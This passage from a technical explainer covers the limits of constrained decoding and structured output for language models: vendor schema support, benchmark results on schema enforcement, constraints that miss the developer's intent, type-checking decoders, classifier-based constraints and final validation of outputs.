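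Masking only the answer lowered accuracy in one test reported by Reddy and colleagues. A small reasoning model scored 63.2% on MATH-500 in free text, but 51.2% when a mask applied only after its reasoning. It scored 62.6% when a second model did the formatting. That setup changed both the formatting model and the procedure, so the two effects can't be separated.

### What would settle it

The studies agree that a model should reason before it fills in the answer, that small models often reason worse inside JSON than in free text, and that separating reasoning from formatting in some way recovers much of the loss. They still disagree about how much the mask adds to this loss when the prompt already specifies the format.

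The easiest test would be to use the judge from Lee and colleagues' study to rescore Reddy and colleagues' MATH-500 outputs, with and without the mask, regardless of answer format. If the gap of up to 27.6 points shrinks to about 4, notation and scoring caused most of it. If the gap persists, the mask does harm those models' reasoning.

A new experiment should use one prompt that shows the schema, with the reasoning field first and a grammar that allows every symbol a solution might need. It should report separate scores for correct answers in any format and for correct answers that a program can read. It should also separate the questions where the free output was already valid, since an exact mask can't change those outputs under greedy decoding. The open models in these studies had at most 32 billion parameters, so the experiment should include larger ones.

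## What can still be wrong when the constraint is satisfied?

A proof that a decoder is sound covers only the constraint that the decoder enforces. The decoder may enforce a weaker constraint than the developer wrote, and the written constraint may not express what the developer meant.

### What the commercial services enforce

OpenAI promises that its models will "always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema". Anthropic uses the word "guarantee", and Google promises "predictable, type-safe results". JSON Schema is a large language for describing data, however, and each company supports a different part of it:

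| Schema feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemas that refer to themselves, such as trees | yes | no | yes |
| Minimum and maximum of a number | yes | no | yes |
| Minimum and maximum length of a list | yes | only a minimum of 0 or 1 | yes |
| Optional fields | no, but a field may be null | up to 24 per request | yes |
| Fields whose names aren't known in advance | no | no | yes |

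The lists of supported schema features keep changing. Google, for example, added support for self-referring schemas and numeric limits (*Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*). A schema can also be too large. OpenAI accepts at most 5,000 fields and ten levels of nesting, and Anthropic stops preparing a schema after 180 seconds.

If a schema uses an unsupported feature, OpenAI and Anthropic return an error, which alerts the developer. But most of Anthropic's helper libraries avoid the error by weakening the schema. Suppose a field for the number of dogs in a sled team has a maximum of 16. The library removes the maximum, notes it in the field's description and sends the modified schema. The note makes the model more likely to stay within the limit, but the mask would allow 40. Some of the helpers then check the response against the original schema and catch the 40, but a helper without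 this check would pass it on.

OpenAI and Anthropic both exempt refusals from the schema, as well as responses that reach the token limit. OpenAI puts a refusal in a separate field. Anthropic marks it with a stop code but still returns HTTP status 200, which means success, so a program that only checks for errors would try to read the refusal as data.

Anthropic documents one more exception. If a schema lists the permitted values of a field, the model may return one of them with different capitalization. In Anthropic's example, the list contains "Conversation topic 3" and the output contains "Conversation Topic 3". The response breaks the schema but finishes normally, with no error or special stop code. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization when they compare such values.

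### Schemas that engines reject or weaken

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this kind of gap occurs. The researchers collected 9,558 schemas from sources such as GitHub, function-calling data and the configuration files of Kubernetes, a system for running server software. They tested four open engines and the services of OpenAI and Google.

For each schema, they recorded whether the system accepted it without an error. If it did, a model wrote one output under the constraint, and a separate program compared that output with the original schema. The open engines all used Llama 3.2 1B. These are the results for GitHub schemas with 30 to 100 fields:

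| System | Schemas accepted | Schemas with a valid output | Valid share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without constraints | 100% | 38% | 38% |
| Guidance | 79% | 69% | 87% |
| llama.cpp | 77% | 57% | 74% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 52% | 66% |
| Outlines | 72% | 29% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 13% | 12% | 92% |

OpenAI accepted few schemas, but its output usually conformed to the ones it accepted. The figure for Outlines is low mostly because Outlines was slow, and Geng and colleagues counted an output as a failure if it took more than 40 seconds. The last column therefore doesn't distinguish slow engines from engines that enforced too little.

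A second test separates the two. The organization behind JSON Schema maintains an official test suite, with 45 categories of schema features. Each test pairs a schema with documents that it should allow and documents that it should forbid. An engine passes if it can generate every document of the first kind and blocks every document of the second. The table counts the categories in which each type of failure occurred at least once:

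| Failure | Guidance | llama.cpp | Outlines | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine rejects the schema | 25 | 37 | 42 | 3 |
| Engine blocks a valid document | 7 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| Engine allows an invalid document | 1 | 7 | 8 | 38 |

XGrammar accepted almost every schema, but in 38 of the 45 categories it enforced a weaker constraint than the schema at least once, and the developer would see no error. The low counts for Outlines and llama.cpp in the last row are partly misleading, since an engine can't weaken a schema it has rejected. Geng and colleagues consider a permissive engine legitimate if its developers are open about it, because the model often follows the parts of the schema that the engine doesn't enforce.

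The project that makes Guidance also hosts the benchmark, so Guidance's first place should be treated with some caution. The engines in this test are from January 2025 and have changed since, but *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (October 2026) notes that commercial features still differ by company and version in how strictly they enforce a schema. A developer can test an engine's enforcement by giving it a few documents that the schema forbids and checking that the mask blocks them.

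### When the formula misses the meaning

Now suppose the decoder enforces exactly what the developer wrote. Small word constraints already go wrong in several ways:

| Constraint | Text | Result | What the developer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "cat" must not appear | Sled dogs need education. | fails | pass |
| The letters "cat" must appear | Sled dogs need education. | passes | fail |
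| run or runs or running | The dogs ran home. | fails | pass |
| "refund" must appear | We never give a refund. | passes | fail |
| "stupid" must not appear | You have the brains of a sled. | passes | fail |

The problems in the first two rows come from matching letters instead of words. Kim and colleagues matched letters in their experiment with "amazing", so a text containing only "amazingly" would also have passed. With whole-word matching, "education" no longer counts as containing "cat", but a ban on "cat" misses "cats" again.

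A missing word form makes a ban too weak and a requirement too strict. In the third row, the developer forgot to list "ran", so the decoder has to add one of the listed forms to a sentence that didn't need it, and might write "The dogs ran home after a run."

The refund example is harder to repair. The developer wanted the text to offer a refund, but the constraint only requires the word "refund". Also banning "never" would block acceptable sentences such as "We never refuse a refund" and still allow "We reject all refund requests."

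No list of banned words can cover every paraphrase of an insult, so many continuations generated with a mask in the test by Ahmed and colleagues were still toxic, although none contained a listed word.

### Well-formed data with the wrong values

Function calls have the same problem, and there the consequences can be worse because a program acts on them. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested this with 300 restaurant orders. The model received a customer's message and a menu of seven dishes. It had to return a JSON object that accepted the order, asked for clarification or rejected the order for safety. A program compared the object with a correct answer. With the provider's structured output mode switched on, the results were:

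| Model | Matches the schema | Completely correct | Accepted an order it should have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Gemma and Qwen3 each produced a valid object that mishandled a customer's order. When one customer wrote "I'm allergic to peanuts. Get me satay noodles.", Gemma accepted the order. When another asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, Qwen3 ordered two with avocado.

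The "completely correct" column is harsh, because leaving out a default size counts as a failure. The menu and messages are also artificial, and stronger models would do better. But the experiment shows that the schema contributed little to correctness. For Llama, structured output raised the share of valid objects from 68.7% to 100%, but the share of correct ones rose only from 31.7% to 36.0%, which could be due to chance. Unsafe acceptances fell from 13.3% to 8.3%, a drop too large to be due to chance.

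A more detailed schema would prevent some of these mistakes. One customer asked for a burger with pineapple, which the restaurant didn't offer, and Qwen3 accepted the order. If the schema listed the permitted additions for each dish, the mask would make "pineapple" impossible. But the mask couldn't make the model ask the customer what to do, and the model might order a plain burger instead. The peanut case is harder because the satay noodles would be a fine order from anyone else. The constraint would have to depend on the customer's message, and a program would have to understand that message before it could write the constraint. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise notes that a grammar for tool calls doesn't change which function the model has chosen.

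A schema can cause a wrong value. Suppose it requires the number of dogs in a sled team, but the text is about a skiing holiday. The mask allows only digits, so the model has to give a number. OpenAI warns that the model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling it to return empty values then. This works only if the schema permits an empty value, such as null.

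Larger models also return valid data with wrong values. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on extracting data from PDF documents. For one type of document, 90% of the outputs were valid, but the pass rate for field contents was only 12.5%. The models had the schema in the prompt and no mask, but a mask would have directly affected only the validity rate. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), the best model got 83.0% of the values right from text, 67.2% from images and 23.7% from audio. The rate of valid JSON was much higher for all three.

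### How far can a formal constraint reach?

Constraints can capture more than format. Maninger and colleagues built masks from web service specifications, which removed illegal calls and raised the share of completely correct ones by 143% to 209% on average, depending on how much of the call the prompt already contained. Many calls were still wrong, because the models had been wrong most of the time without the masks. When the researchers added documentation to the prompt, the models often started to include arguments that the task didn't need. All of these arguments could be legal, in which case the masks would allow them.

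For program code, a type checker goes further by testing whether the parts of a program fit together, for instance whether a function that should return a number does. Mündler and colleagues (2025) built a decoder that enforces these checks for TypeScript code, and it reduced compilation errors by more than half.

Checking types during decoding is difficult because an unfinished program can look wrong and still be completed correctly. Suppose a function must return a number, and the model has written `return name`, where `name` is text. The decoder can't reject this, because the model may continue with `.length`, which gives the number of characters. But it must block a semicolon, which would end the statement with the wrong type. For each candidate token, the decoder therefore searches for a chain of operations that leads from the expression's type to the required type, and it blocks the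 token if no such chain exists.

ChopChop, the system by Nagy and colleagues, lets developers write such checks for properties of their own choice. Their introductory example asks for a sum of odd numbers with an even total. Suppose the model has written `1+2` and the candidates for the next token are `+` and `2`. ChopChop proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the possible readings of the text so far. The number 2 may be finished, or more digits may follow.
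2. For each reading, it builds a description of all the programs that could result. There are infinitely many, but a description that refers back to itself, such as "a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number", covers them in a few lines.
3. It applies functions that the developer has written, called pruners. One removes programs that contain an even number, and another removes programs with an odd total.
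4. It allows a token only if some program is left.

After `1+2+`, the 2 is finished and even, so no valid completion is left and `+` is illegal. After `1+22`, the model could still write `1+221`, which adds up to 222, so `2` is legal.

The pruners may be approximate. If a pruner keeps too many programs, the decoder stays sound but may follow a dead end and return nothing. If it removes valid programs, the decoder can never output them and is no longer complete.

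Nagy and colleagues used ChopChop to enforce types in part of TypeScript and to make a model rewrite a program without changing what it does. In both cases, the outputs met the constraint more often than those of an unconstrained model or one constrained only by a grammar, with little extra computation. The rewriting constraint comes close to what the developer intends, but only because the developer already has a correct program to compare with. Type checking is a much weaker constraint. For example, if the task is to count the words in a name, `return name.length` has the right type but gives the wrong answer.

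### Why no decoder can check everything a program does

Constraining a program's behavior directly would be better, for example by requiring that it never prints "cat". A checker can verify this for some programs, but none can verify it for every program, even once the program is fully written.

To see why, suppose such a checker existed. Take any program P and build a new one that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "cat". The new program prints "cat" exactly when P stops, so the checker could tell, for every program, whether it stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

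This is a stronger limit than the one for word puzzles, where a slow program could still find the answer.

Nagy and colleagues point out that a decoder may be unable to determine whether a prefix can still lead to a valid output, even when every finished program is easy to check. Suppose the output must be a program followed by a number of steps, and the program must stop within that many steps. A finished output can be checked by running the program for that long. But when the model has written the program and not yet the number, the decoder has to determine whether the program ever stops. A length limit makes this question answerable in principle, though with 20 digits available for the number, the decoder might have to run the program for 10^20 steps.

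Type checkers avoid the problem by rejecting some correct programs. In TypeScript, the following line causes an error:

`let n: number = Math.random() >= 0 ? 2 : "two"`

`Math.random()` is never negative, so `n` would always be 2. The type checker doesn't account for this and rejects the line because one of the branches contains text. A developer could also run the program on test cases, but that shows only how it behaves on those inputs.

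### When a classifier defines the constraint

No formula defines properties such as tone, so developers use a trained classifier instead. For the stories in the GUARD experiment, Kim and colleagues defined a happy ending as a last sentence that an emotion classifier scored above 0.98. Rejection sampling guarantees that every accepted story meets this hard constraint, but the ending may still not be happy. For example, a story that ends with the sarcastic sentence "What a wonderful way to lose a house" passes if the classifier scores that sentence above 0.98.

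Such mistakes can be surprisingly common among the accepted texts, even if the classifier rarely makes them. The original model passed the test 0.5% of the time. With invented numbers for the rest, suppose it writes 100,000 stories:

| | Stories | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ending really is happy | 400 | 400 |
| Ending isn't happy | 99,600 | 100 |

The classifier wrongly accepts only one in a thousand stories with unhappy endings, but 100 of the 500 accepted stories, or 20%, have an unhappy ending. This happens because rejection sampling discards nearly all the texts that the classifier judged correctly and keeps all of its false positives. False positives make up a larger share of the accepted texts when the property is rarer. If only 100 of the sampled stories had been happy, half of the accepted ones would be mistakes.

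Raising the threshold helps if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, which a developer can find out only by reading accepted texts. A general accuracy figure won't show this, because it mostly reflects easy cases that the sampler rejects.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD can produce undesirable text if the test is faulty. They also suggest using it to enforce safety rules and to stop users from tricking a model into harmful answers. For these uses, the test would probably have to be at least partly a classifier, and users trying to trick the model would look for texts that it misjudges. The guarantee would still hold formally, but it would be little indication of how much harmful text gets through.

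### Checking the finished text

The practical answer to most of these problems is to check the finished text with a separate program before anything acts on it. Google tells developers to validate values and handle outputs that follow the schema but are wrong. Li recommends checking each order against the menu and the safety rules, and asking the customer if the order fails the check.

For the satay noodles, the program would look up the dish's allergens and compare them with the customer's. It must not rely only on the model's output, because the model also writes the list of the customer's allergies, and if it leaves out peanuts, the order looks safe. In Li's test with structured output, 4.7% of the orders did not preserve the stated allergens correctly. A safer program would also search the original message for allergens or show the customer the list before placing the order.

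Checking the output against the schema again can still catch errors even if someone has proved the decoder sound, because the proof is about an algorithm and the service runs software that may differ from it. A published design can also contain a mistake, as Bhat and colleagues found with GreatGramma.

The decoder may also be wrong about what its tokens spell. A model outputs token numbers, and the decoder uses a table to convert each number into characters. Suppose a developer installs a new model but keeps the old table, and token 93 has changed from `]` to `}`. The automaton follows this text and accepts it:

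`{"dogs":[3]}`

The program that receives the output gets this one:

`{"dogs":[3}}`

Every step of the proof still holds for the decoder's internal record of the text, but the actual output differs from that record. Checking the actual characters reveals the mistake immediately. The same check also catches unfinished output, refusals that the program treated as data, and values with the wrong capitalization.

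The check should share as little as possible with the decoder, because if both use the same faulty code to read the schema, both will make the same mistake. If their faults are independent, a check that misses one invalid output in 100 reduces the rate of invalid outputs that get through from one in 10,000 to one in a million. But a second check of the same schema can't find a mistake in the schema itself. Finding that mistake requires a test of something else, such as the menu.

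A sound decoder should never produce a complete output that fails a validity check, so even one failure points to a fault in the software, and a developer should look for the cause before retrying. With prompting alone, invalid outputs are ordinary, and the program can try again.
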